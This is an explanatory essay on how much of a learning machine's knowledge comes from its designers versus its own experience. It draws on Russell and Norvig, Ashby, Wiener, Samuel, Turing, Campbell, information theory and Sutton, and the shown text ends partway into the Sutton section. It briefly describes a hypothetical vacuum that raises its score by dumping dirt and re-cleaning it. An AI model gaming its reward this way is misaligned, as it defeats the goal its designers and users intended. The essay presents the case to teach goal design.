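# How far machines that learn from experience can replace the knowledge of their human designers

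## What a designer specifies and what a machine can learn

People can give a machine the knowledge it needs for a task by writing instructions in advance for the situations they foresee, or they can build a machine that changes its own instructions based on what happens when it acts. Most working systems do some of each. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have long disputed how much of the designers' knowledge learning can replace. The question is difficult partly because designers do many different jobs. The word "designer" covers anyone who specifies part of a machine or its training, including the people who pick its goal, data and tests.

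A robot vacuum cleaner shows how the work can be divided between designer and machine. The simplest model follows a fixed route. An engineer measures the flat and writes down each step: four metres forward, turn right, half a metre forward. This works until somebody moves the sofa. A better model learns a map. Its engineer writes a program that turns distance readings and wheel rotations into a floor plan, and a rule for sweeping any floor plan in parallel strips. The machine now locates the sofa with its own sensors, but it sweeps in strips because the engineer chose that pattern. A third model learns how to clean by trial and error. It tries rooms in different orders and at different speeds, receives a score each time, and keeps what scored well. No one programmed it to sweep in strips, and it may never do so. But an engineer still wrote the scoring rule and chose the wheels, the brush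 and the movements that the machine can try.

All three machines have a controller (also called a policy), the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. The engineer writes the whole controller for the fixed-route vacuum. In the habit-learning vacuum, most of the controller comes from experience, meaning data from the machine's own actions and their results.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

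*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), the field's standard textbook, uses this difference to define autonomy. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. It lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own "percepts and learning processes". Percepts are what the sensors deliver, and prior knowledge is whatever is built into a machine before its own experience begins. The 2010 version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, has only "percepts". The addition matters because a machine can consult its sensors at every step without learning anything.

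The textbook's vacuum cleaner is such a machine. Its world has two squares, A and B. If the current square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other controller can expect to score higher. But the designer supplied every fact that makes this true. If there were also a penalty of one point per movement, the machine would lose points by moving back and forth between two clean squares. If dirt can return, a vacuum that learns where and when dirt appears will do better than one that does not.

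Russell and Norvig take their examples of fragile prior knowledge from insects. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the behaviour fails when it isn't. The sphex wasp drags its paralysed prey to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the prey. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. According to the textbook, it does this dozens of times if the prey keeps being moved.

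The wasp is a worse example than the beetle because the evidence about it is mixed. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her routine. Fabre also tried a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Later observers also got mixed results, which the popular version leaves out. Other studies of digger wasps show inborn routines that depend on fresh information. A mother of the species *Ammophila pubescens* reopens her burrow two or three days after laying. According to *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, she then brings food, waits, abandons the nest, or empties it and starts again, depending on what she finds. *An 'instinct for learning'* describes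 how the biologist Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pinecones around a wasp's nest and shifted the ring while she was away. When she returned, she searched for the nest in relation to the cones. An inborn habit of surveying the place on departure had enabled her to learn the landmarks.

Built-in knowledge of that kind supports learning, and Russell and Norvig recommend it for machines. Without experience or help from its designer, an agent could only act at random. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they can learn for themselves, and a designer can reasonably do the same for a robot. Russell and Norvig add that, with enough experience, a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of the knowledge it started with.

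That independence covers only the machine's knowledge of its surroundings. After a year in one flat, the habit-learning vacuum may no longer rely on its engineer's first guess about where crumbs fall, but it will still depend on the engineer's choice of dirt sensor and on somebody's idea of a clean floor. Russell and Norvig place the standard of success outside the learning agent, because an agent that could change the standard might fit it to whatever it already did. The agent's sensors cannot supply the standard either. A chess program may detect that it has checkmated its opponent, but something other than its sensors has to define that as good. A machine can therefore be highly autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense while other people set its goal entirely.

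### Eight things somebody has to settle

Russell and Norvig start any design from the performance measure, the environment, the actuators (the parts that act) and the sensors. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, adds decisions specific to learning, including which data to collect, how to represent them and which learning biases suit the problem. Combining the two lists and splitting some entries gives eight things that somebody must specify for a learning machine.

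| Item | What somebody settles | For the habit-learning vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Body and sensors | What the machine is made of and what it can detect | Two wheels, a brush, a bumper, a dirt sensor |
| Available actions | The moves open to the controller | "Go to the hall", or a speed for each wheel |
| Input features | The form in which sensor readings reach the controller | A room number and a dirt level, or raw camera pixels |
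| Examples | Cases of good behaviour that people supply | Recordings of a person steering, or none |
| Goal | The score that training pushes upwards | Grams of dirt collected, or area of clean floor |
| Training environment | The place where experience happens | One flat, a hundred flats, or a simulator (a program that imitates the physical world) |
| Learning rule | The procedure that turns experience into changes in the controller | Reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary algorithm |
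| Tests | The trials that decide whether the result is good enough | A week in flats that the machine has never cleaned |

A different person may decide each of the eight items, and "none" can be a valid entry, as it is for examples. Machines can also take over an item from people. Poole and Mackworth describe recognizing handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 black or white points. The grid allows 2^784 different images, far too many to list with their correct answers. Engineers used to define features such as line segments by hand. Modern vision systems learn their features from millions or billions of images and videos, so designers now face a much larger decision about data instead of one about input features.

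The items also affect one another. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can keep raising its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They advise scoring it on how clean the floor is instead. An engineer could also keep the original score but give the machine no way to empty its own bin, so that the limit on its actions would compensate for a badly chosen goal.

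### Reinforcement learning

Outside toy worlds, a designer cannot write a controller as a table that lists an action for every possible history of percepts. *Intelligent Agents* puts the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Designers must write a much shorter controller or a procedure that finds a good one.

Reinforcement learning is one such procedure. It changes a controller by trial and error so that the controller collects more reward. The reward is a number that the machine receives after it acts, and the machine is never told which action was right.

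Take a vacuum that has finished the kitchen and can go next to the bedroom or to the hall. Its reward is the number of grams of dirt it picks up there. The controller keeps an estimate of the reward for each choice, both starting at 0. It usually picks the choice with the higher estimate, and on one run in ten it picks at random. After each run it corrects the estimate for the room it visited:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

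With a step size of one half, each correction closes half the gap between what the controller predicted and what the machine found.

| Run | Room | Why this room | Reward | Bedroom estimate | Hall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedroom | Tie, random pick | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bedroom | Higher estimate | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Hall | Random trial | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Hall | Higher estimate | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
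| 5 | Hall | Higher estimate | 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

The random trial on run 3 allows the vacuum to discover that the hall is dirtier. Without such trials, the bedroom's estimate would have moved gradually towards 2 while the hall's stayed at 0, and the vacuum would have kept cleaning the less dirty room indefinitely.

Many useful actions bring no immediate reward. Driving down a clean corridor collects no dirt, but it leads to the playroom. Reinforcement learning handles this by crediting an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of the next situation's value. If the corridor yields 0, the estimate for the playroom is 8 and the discount is 0.9, the corridor's target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With a step size of one half, one correction raises the corridor's estimate from 0 to 3.6. Over many runs, credit spreads backwards from the places that give rewards to the moves that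 lead there.

The arithmetic also shows how prior knowledge in a starting estimate fades. An engineer who suspects that halls are dirty could start the hall's estimate at 5 instead of 0. With a step size of one half, the weight of that guess halves at every visit and is 1/1024 after ten visits. But the choice of grams as the reward affects every correction at full strength for as long as the machine learns, and so do the two available rooms and the sensor that weighs the dirt.

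### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm varies whole candidate designs at random, scores them, keeps the best, and varies those again. The score comes from a fitness function, which somebody has to write. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The candidates are four random strings of eight bits, and a string's fitness is the number of ones in it.

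| Starting string | Fitness | String in the next generation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 |

The algorithm first chooses parents, with chances in proportion to fitness. The four scores add up to 12, so B has a chance of one half at each draw and C a chance of one twelfth. In Mitchell's example, the draws give the pairs B and D, then B and C. In the next step, crossover, two parents swap parts. B and D swap everything after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110, while B and C happen not to swap and pass on exact copies. Finally, mutation flips single bits at random, but rarely. One flip turns 10110100 into 10110000, and another turns the copy of B into 01101110. The four new strings replace the old ones and the cycle starts again.

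Average fitness rises from 3 to 3.5, although the best string has disappeared. All of the gain comes from selection. The chosen parents average 4, crossover only moves ones between strings, and both mutations happen to lower fitness. Mutation is useful over longer runs because it can produce a one in a position where every surviving string has a zero.

For a vacuum cleaner, each bit could set one behavior, such as turning left or right after a bump, and fitness could be the area of clean floor after an hour. Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 candidates and 50 to 500 or more generations as typical. Even 50 candidates over 50 generations would need 2,500 hours of cleaning, which is a strong reason to use a simulator. The method also wastes information, because it uses only the final score of each candidate and not which moves earned it. Reinforcement learning, as in the example of the two rooms, can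 make a correction after every action. But an evolutionary algorithm needs only a way to vary a design and a way to score it, so it can vary the shape of a body as readily as the settings of a controller.

### Behaviour, conditions and responsibility

When a learned machine does something surprising, people who ask who was behind it may mean who specified the behaviour, who specified the conditions under which the machine learned it, or who is responsible for it. An experiment by Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan, described by Mitchell, separates specifying the behaviour from specifying the conditions. Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player nothing. Axelrod encoded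 each strategy as a string of 70 letters, and its moves depended on the three previous games. A strategy's fitness was its average score against eight fixed opponents, chosen from strategies that people had submitted to an earlier tournament.

Axelrod specified none of the strategies that evolved. Most resembled the tournament's winner, TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, but the algorithm often found strategies that scored substantially higher. Mitchell warns against calling these better than anything people had designed, because they exploited weaknesses in several of the eight opponents and might do poorly against others. Axelrod then had the evolving strategies play one another instead. Uncooperative strategies spread first, but after about 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection took over. Axelrod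 edited no strategy in either experiment, but his choice of opponents strongly influenced which ones flourished.

Two people can both be right about the same machine when one says it contains only what its makers put in and the other replies that it found its strategy by itself. The first may be thinking of the conditions its makers specified, and the second of the machine's behaviour.

Whether a behaviour was specified or learned does not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose the habit-learning vacuum finds that crossing the hall at full speed collects more dirt per minute, and one day it breaks a vase. No engineer wrote the habit, but engineers chose a reward that ignored breakages and tested the machine in flats without vases. Whether they should pay for the vase depends on other facts, such as whether they could have foreseen the habit, what the manufacturer promised, whether the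 owner ignored a warning, and what the local law requires. A manufacturer can owe compensation for behaviour that none of its staff specified or expected.

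## The argument that a machine's knowledge comes from its engineers and from evolution

People who believe that a machine contains only what its makers put into it can defend the belief with an argument that runs past the makers to evolution:

1. A machine needs knowledge to act competently.
2. Engineers put that knowledge into the machine.
3. The engineers' own abilities came from evolution and culture.
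4. Therefore the machine adds no knowledge of its own.

The claim that competence needs knowledge is easy to accept if "knowledge" means anything inside a machine that makes its choices better than chance. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built some of the first adaptive machines, shows that a right answer is worth little without such knowledge. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, or about 73 binary digits if each symbol is one of 50. Air molecules turn left or right as they collide. Ashby counted each turn as a binary digit and calculated that a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But it produces cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A mathematician, unlike the air, can pick out the true equation, and Ashby concluded that intelligence lies in selecting.

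Few people would deny that engineers owe their abilities to evolution and culture, so the argument depends mostly on the premise that engineers put all of a machine's knowledge into it. But "put in" is vague. An engineer can write a fact into a program, write rules that imply a fact she has never worked out, or install a sensor that later detects a fact.

### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

The classic statement of the premise comes from Ada Lovelace's 1840s memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed. The engine "has no pretensions to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950) quotes the passage in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it leaves open whether someone could build electronic equipment that learns, though the machines of Lovelace's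 time had given her no reason to expect it. Turing adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learns. Lovelace's claim could be true even of a machine that learns, because people may know how to order a machine to learn.

Turing also considered another form of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that his machines often surprised him, usually because he had rushed his calculations of what they would do and made mistakes. He expected critics to say that such surprises reflected no credit on the machine. He thought the criticism rested on the false assumption that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who assumes this will see no value in "the mere working out of consequences". In reply to a different objection,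 he described a small program of his for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones, to show that people may watch a machine for a long time without discovering the rules it follows.

A decade later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular premise that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). His main evidence was a checkers program from IBM. It scored possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and periodically examined the record of past games to work out which weights correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener admitted that its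 list of factors was rigid and that it was clumsy in the endgame, where it kept using a strategy suited to a crowded board. But he saw originality in its tactics and even in its choice of weights.

The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, similarly told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

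Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about the program than about what counts as a designer's contribution to it. Samuel had not chosen the final weights, and Wiener did not suppose that they came from nowhere. Samuel counted whatever followed from his rules as his own contribution, a step Turing had called a fallacy. Samuel's reply is much stronger if limited to goals. The program revised its weights to win, and nothing in its games could have changed that goal to losing.

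Samuel's loss to his own program is weak evidence for Wiener. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already said that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", and a program can do so without learning anything, by following its designer's method faster and with fewer slips. The new weights are better evidence, because they came from games that nobody had played when Samuel wrote the program.

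Wiener worried chiefly about speed. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but they might do so only long after it had finished its task. That delay would be a reason for concern even if every move followed from the programmer's rules. Samuel was never persuaded, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also thought that Wiener had earlier underrated computers by assuming that tasks that were difficult for them would prove impossible.

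### Ashby's chess player and the use of randomness

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He answered that it can, if it varies its play at random and uses the results of its games to correct its play.

A chess program that makes ten yes-or-no choices of style, such as whether to castle early, can play in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. If exactly one of these beats a certain opponent, the machine can find it even though the designer has no idea which it is. The machine picks a style at random, plays a game, discards the style if it loses, and picks again from those that remain. It needs 512.5 games on average to find the winning style. From then on it uses a style its designer could not have identified to beat an opponent the designer may never have beaten.

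Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. The example supports their objection. If a fixed list from 0000000000 to 1111111111 replaces the random picks, the search still takes 512.5 games on average, as long as the winning style is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. Purely random picks that could repeat styles already tried would take an average of 1,024 games. It takes ten binary digits to single out one style from 1,024, and the machine got all ten from its wins and losses.

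Their objection removes the randomness from Ashby's argument but leaves the correction from results, which is enough for the argument to hold. An introduction printed with Ashby's later paper summarizes the 1952 argument in terms of this correction. If the designer builds a machine that can use information from its own experience, the machine can come to show more design than the designer put in. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment.

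Ashby's Homeostat was a working machine of this type. Four boxes of components acted on one another, and whenever four needles strayed from their central positions, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes until the needles settled again. It took the changes from a table of random numbers that provided about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which of them would succeed. He expected critics to say that the variation still came from the designer, who had supplied the table. His remedy was to connect the machine to a source of noise, such as a vacuum tube. By Bigelow and Wiesner's reasoning, this does not help, because the noise, though independent of the designer, is no better than the table as a guide to which combinations work.

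Ashby's comparison with engines gives a better defence. An engineer of the Middle Ages could have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts into it, so no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory turning, because his small effort releases the energy in the coal. Ashby thought that a designer could amplify selection in the same way. If he chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, his decision is worth one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. His secretary then picks Green's number out of 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The extra bits come from the directory, without which the secretary could only dial at random. A machine can likewise select more than its designer did if it can consult something the designer did not write.

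A machine that has something to consult may still have too many candidates to test. Ashby imagined a solution with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A machine that had to test whole combinations would have 100^1000 to try. If it could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. A designer who sees that a problem splits up this way and builds the search to match has supplied very valuable prior knowledge, even if she doesn't know the solution.

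Ashby also compared problem-solving with receiving a message. One party looks at each candidate while another signals "reject" or "accept". The selection is most efficient when the two signals are equally likely. In the chess example nearly every signal is "reject", so the machine learns very little from each game. If each game showed which half of the remaining styles contained the winner, ten games would be enough to find it. Designers can therefore greatly speed up learning by choosing feedback that divides the candidates more evenly, which they can also do without knowing the answer.

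### Evolution as a process that a machine can run

Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh drew a bolder conclusion than Ashby's from computer experiments. In their 1966 book, they wrote that the old saying "the computer never knows more than the programmer" was "simply no longer true". *Evolutionary Computing*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* by the psychologist Gary Cziko, describes how their method made predictions. The program started with one set of rules that turned inputs into a prediction. It made a copy with one small random change, compared the predictions of the two sets, kept the better set, and repeated this until the error was small enough or time ran out.

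Cziko compares this to a person who knows nothing about cooking trying to improve a stew. She changes one thing in the recipe at random, tastes both versions, and keeps the better one. An experienced cook would notice that the stew was too spicy and use less chilli, but the novice gets no hint about what to change. The stew still improves, by the taster's standards. Fogel's team had to give the computer an exact goal and a limit on its expenditure, and Cziko calls their results "quite modest". But the results show that a programmer doesn't have to supply the solution or the steps that lead to it. The knowledge in the final rules came from comparing predictions with data, so the programmer may not have had it, though somebody had to provide the data.

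These experiments fit a general theory that the American psychologist Donald Campbell named evolutionary epistemology, which holds that every gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. A variation is blind if it is produced without advance knowledge that it will succeed. Genes vary blindly, and the environment retains some of them. On Campbell's account, an animal's trials and errors, a person's thoughts and a science's hypotheses follow the same pattern, and each process can store knowledge from earlier trials and use it to guide later ones. Cziko's book extends the theory and applies it to computers.

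If Campbell is right, evolution is one instance of a process that a machine can also run, so the premise that engineers came from evolution counts against the conclusion. If nothing could come out of a process unless a knower had put it in, evolution could never have produced engineers, since no knower who understood eyes or hands was behind the first living things. A defender could answer that evolution did have a source of knowledge in the environment, where some variants died and others survived. But a machine can have an environment as well. The defender could also reply that the argument applies only to machines. Samuel took roughly this line when he wrote that to disagree with him was to believe in magic or to think the human will an illusion. He then needed to explain what the will contributes to knowledge, and the published excerpts do not contain an explanation.

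Campbell's theory is open to doubt as an account of all knowledge. An experienced cook does not vary recipes blindly. A follower of Campbell can reply that the cook's skill came from earlier blind trials, her own or other people's, but the same reply could be given about any skill, so it is difficult to see what evidence would count against the theory. Some learning rules for machines are not blind either. When the vacuum cleaner in the two-room example corrected its estimate, it used the error to determine whether to move the number up or down. These doubts do not save the argument about engineers. The supposed law is false if unguided variation and selection produced some knowledge even once, and anyone who traces the engineers' abilities to evolution has already accepted that they did.

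Evolution on a computer differs from natural evolution because a person usually decides what will survive. *Without Miracles* gives two examples that differ on this point. In the first, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, nine genes, each with 19 possible values, determine a line drawing. The program shows 14 mutated offspring of a drawing, and the user picks one to be the next parent. Dawkins kept picking the one that looked most like an insect, and after 29 generations he was astonished to have an insect-like shape. Each pick from 14 carries at most 3.8 bits of information, so his picks carried up to 110 bits, while 39 bits are enough to identify any one of the 322 billion possible drawings. Dawkins could therefore have supplied all of the selection, although he could not foresee which shapes his genes could draw.

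In Tierra, a program that the biologist Thomas Ray started on January 3, 1990, self-copying programs evolved without anyone choosing which ones survived. Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into a computer's memory, where its descendants competed for space and processing time. Shorter copies with 79 instructions appeared and spread. Later came a version with only 45, too few to copy itself, which used its neighbours' copying code. When such parasites became common, their hosts declined, and then the parasites did too. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites evolved ways around it. Ray had written the first program and the rules of its world but no fitness function, and he never needed to write another organism. But no facts from outside entered Tierra after it started, so its parasites were still consequences of what Ray had written.

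Turing had already proposed a division of labour between evolution, engineer and experience. He estimated that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers could fill it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He preferred to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected this search to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely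 to fix it.

In Turing's scheme, the engineers supply the starting structure and the judgement, and most of what the adult machine knows comes from elsewhere. Turing saw that it could not all come from rewards. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Filling 10^9 binary digits at one reward a second would take almost 32 years without a break. Turing therefore wanted other channels too. A machine that ends up with more knowledge than its rewards could convey must have got the rest from examples or observations, or worked it out.

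People can also be much further removed from the result than Turing's experimenter. The roboticist Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin point out that layers of automatic design may lie between people and a finished product. A person might write an evolutionary algorithm that finds a learning rule, which then trains the controller of a robot. She would have designed the first program and might be unable to explain the last. This distance makes it harder to say that she specified the robot's behaviour, but it does not show that the chain contains any knowledge that was not implicit in the first program. The physicist David Deutsch has a similar doubt about a robot that evolved its walk. To show that the chain contains new knowledge, one has to look for a layer where information enters from the world.

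### Computed knowledge and observed knowledge

A small game shows how much a machine can learn without any such information. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program that knows only these rules learns by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. It soon discovers that a player facing one or two counters can win immediately.

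| Counters left | Best move | Player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take 1 | Wins |
| 2 | Take 2 | Wins |
| 3 | None (leaves 1 or 2) | Loses |
| 4 | Take 1, leaving 3 | Wins |
| 5 | Take 2, leaving 3 | Wins |
| 6 | None (leaves 4 or 5) | Loses |

Each row follows from the rows above it. After enough games, the program will always leave its opponent a multiple of three, which is perfect play. Its designer may never have noticed this pattern, but the rules she wrote down determine it, and she could have worked it out by hand. This is computed knowledge, which the program derives from what it was given.

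A robot that has to stop before it hits a wall can measure the floor's friction by driving at 1 metre per second, locking its wheels and measuring how far it slides. On a level floor, the coefficient of friction is v²/(2gd), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and d is the sliding distance. A slide of 10 centimetres gives 1/(2 × 9.8 × 0.10), or about 0.51. After somebody mops the floor, the robot slides 25 centimetres and gets about 0.20. Both values are compatible with everything in its program, so the robot could not work out which floor it was on by computation alone, and neither could its engineers if they had never seen the building. The engineers supplied the formula and the sensor, but the robot had to slide on the floor to get the coefficient. This is observed knowledge, and the conclusion that the machine adds nothing is false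 here.

Many machines acquire both observed and computed knowledge. The robot computes the safe speed for a corridor from the friction it has observed. A robot that trains only in a simulator acquires computed knowledge, since engineers chose the value of the friction there. If they chose badly, further training will work out the consequences of their mistake. A game can also be a source of observed knowledge if the opponents come from outside the program. Wiener pointed out that good players study the person they face. In his account, Admiral Nelson could be bold because he knew how inexperienced his enemies were at sea. The rules of checkers do not determine a particular human opponent's bad habits, so a program that learns to exploit those habits has learned something that the rules do not contain.

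Defenders of the original argument therefore have a stronger case with self-play than with a robot on an unfamiliar floor. The dispute over self-play depends on whether someone who knows the rules of a game already knows everything that follows from them. Hardly anyone would say that about people, since a person can know the rules of chess without knowing how to beat a grandmaster.

### What information theory implies

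Claude Shannon's theory defines information by unpredictability. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits needed to report what it produced, and a source whose output is certain has an entropy of zero. Algorithmic information theory works with single objects instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Both quantities obey a rule against getting something for nothing. If a fixed procedure f turns x into f(x), the entropy cannot rise, and

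K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x.

In the counter game, x is the rules together with the seed, the number from which the computer generates its apparently random moves, and f is the training program. Apart from the constant, the trained player cannot be more complex than the rules, the seed and the training program combined. Once those are fixed, its entropy is zero, because anyone who ran the training again would get the same player. By either measure, self-play adds almost no information. The same is true for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by self-play. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fill megabytes, but a short text could specify them completely by giving the rules of chess, the training algorithm and the seed.

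In the robot's case, the mathematics supports the other side. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about another quantity. If the engineers' program carries no information about the friction of the floor, nothing the robot computes from the program alone will either. A measurement brings in data from outside, so the limit no longer applies. The theorem also supports Bigelow and Wiesner, because a noisy tube produces plenty of entropy but its output carries no information about which chess style wins.

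Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that a theory must be flawed if it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They blame an assumption in both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories that the observer can compute without limit. For such an observer, a description of AlphaZero's training is as good as the trained player. Anyone else needs thousands of hours of computing to produce the player from the description. The assumption builds the fallacy Turing identified into a mathematical definition.

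Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer can extract from data within a limited number of computing steps, T. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data X, and produce samples, within T steps. Choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data when the program supplies the predictions. Finzi and colleagues call this the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this observer. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data.

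Coin flips have a high time-bounded entropy and next to no epiplexity, since the program "every sequence is equally likely" is short and no other program describes them better. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 is low in both. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string by a fixed procedure, so the string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic computing limits, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to constant. A fixed procedure can thus create apparent randomness by computation alone. Turing's program on the Manchester computer seems to have been similar, in that its answers were unpredictable but contained little for a student to learn.

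Computation can also create learnable structure, and Finzi and colleagues tested when it does. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started rows of 64 cells in random states, ran them for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of disorder and regularity, and the models kept improving as they were given more computing power. All three rules are equally short, and running each one took the same amount of computation. By analogy, a machine may learn a great deal from self-play in one game and nothing in another, and the length of the rules does not predict which.

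A learner can end up with more structure than the process that made its data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow each other one. They showed a model part of the table and hid the rest. The generating program only had to look up probabilities in the table and hide some of them. The model learned to use the visible entries and to work out the hidden ones from the sequence, which the generating program had no procedure for doing. Epiplexity was higher when they hid part of the table than when they hid all or none of it.

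Models learn some of this extra structure because their computing power is limited. A model without enough computing power to run rule 54 step by step has to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues found that, beyond a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. That model had probably found the short rule itself. The theory of chess openings may be the same sort of knowledge, since a player who could search every line to the end of the game would not need it.

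Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. They trained two models on the same chess games, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second order makes prediction harder and yielded higher epiplexity. The model trained on it was better at judging which side was ahead in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. The measure also does not depend on whether the structure holds outside the data. A controller trained in a simulator with the wrong friction could contain a great deal of structure and still fail in the real world.

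## The case for learning everything and the case for building some knowledge in

A robot may be able to discover facts its engineers never knew, but they still have to decide how much knowledge to build in. They could give it a formula for friction and a description of a wall, or let it learn about both by driving around. The best-known advocate of letting it learn is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. He has developed his case over 25 years, beginning with the effort needed to keep a machine's knowledge correct.

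### Knowledge that a machine can check

In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without help from people. If the system can't check what it knows, people have to find and correct its errors, and it can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

Many early chess programmers wrote rules about which kind of move to make in which kind of position, and the rules interacted in ways nobody expected. Even if only pairs of rules can clash, checking a thousand rules takes about a hundred times as much work as checking a hundred, because a hundred rules form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Programs that searched ahead soon did better, because they tested each move by its consequences.

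A program may be able to check only some of its knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, tested its moves by search but judged the resulting positions with a scoring function that people had tuned, while the backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function. Sutton noted that programmers can easily specify what each move does in chess, but not what most actions do outside games. For example, someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office can't be sure the colleague will be there.

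He used a chair to explain what self-checking would involve. A robot with only a visual chair detector depends on people to say which objects are chairs. If it can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without their help. A designer still has to define successful sitting, but that one test can correct thousands of judgements about chairs.

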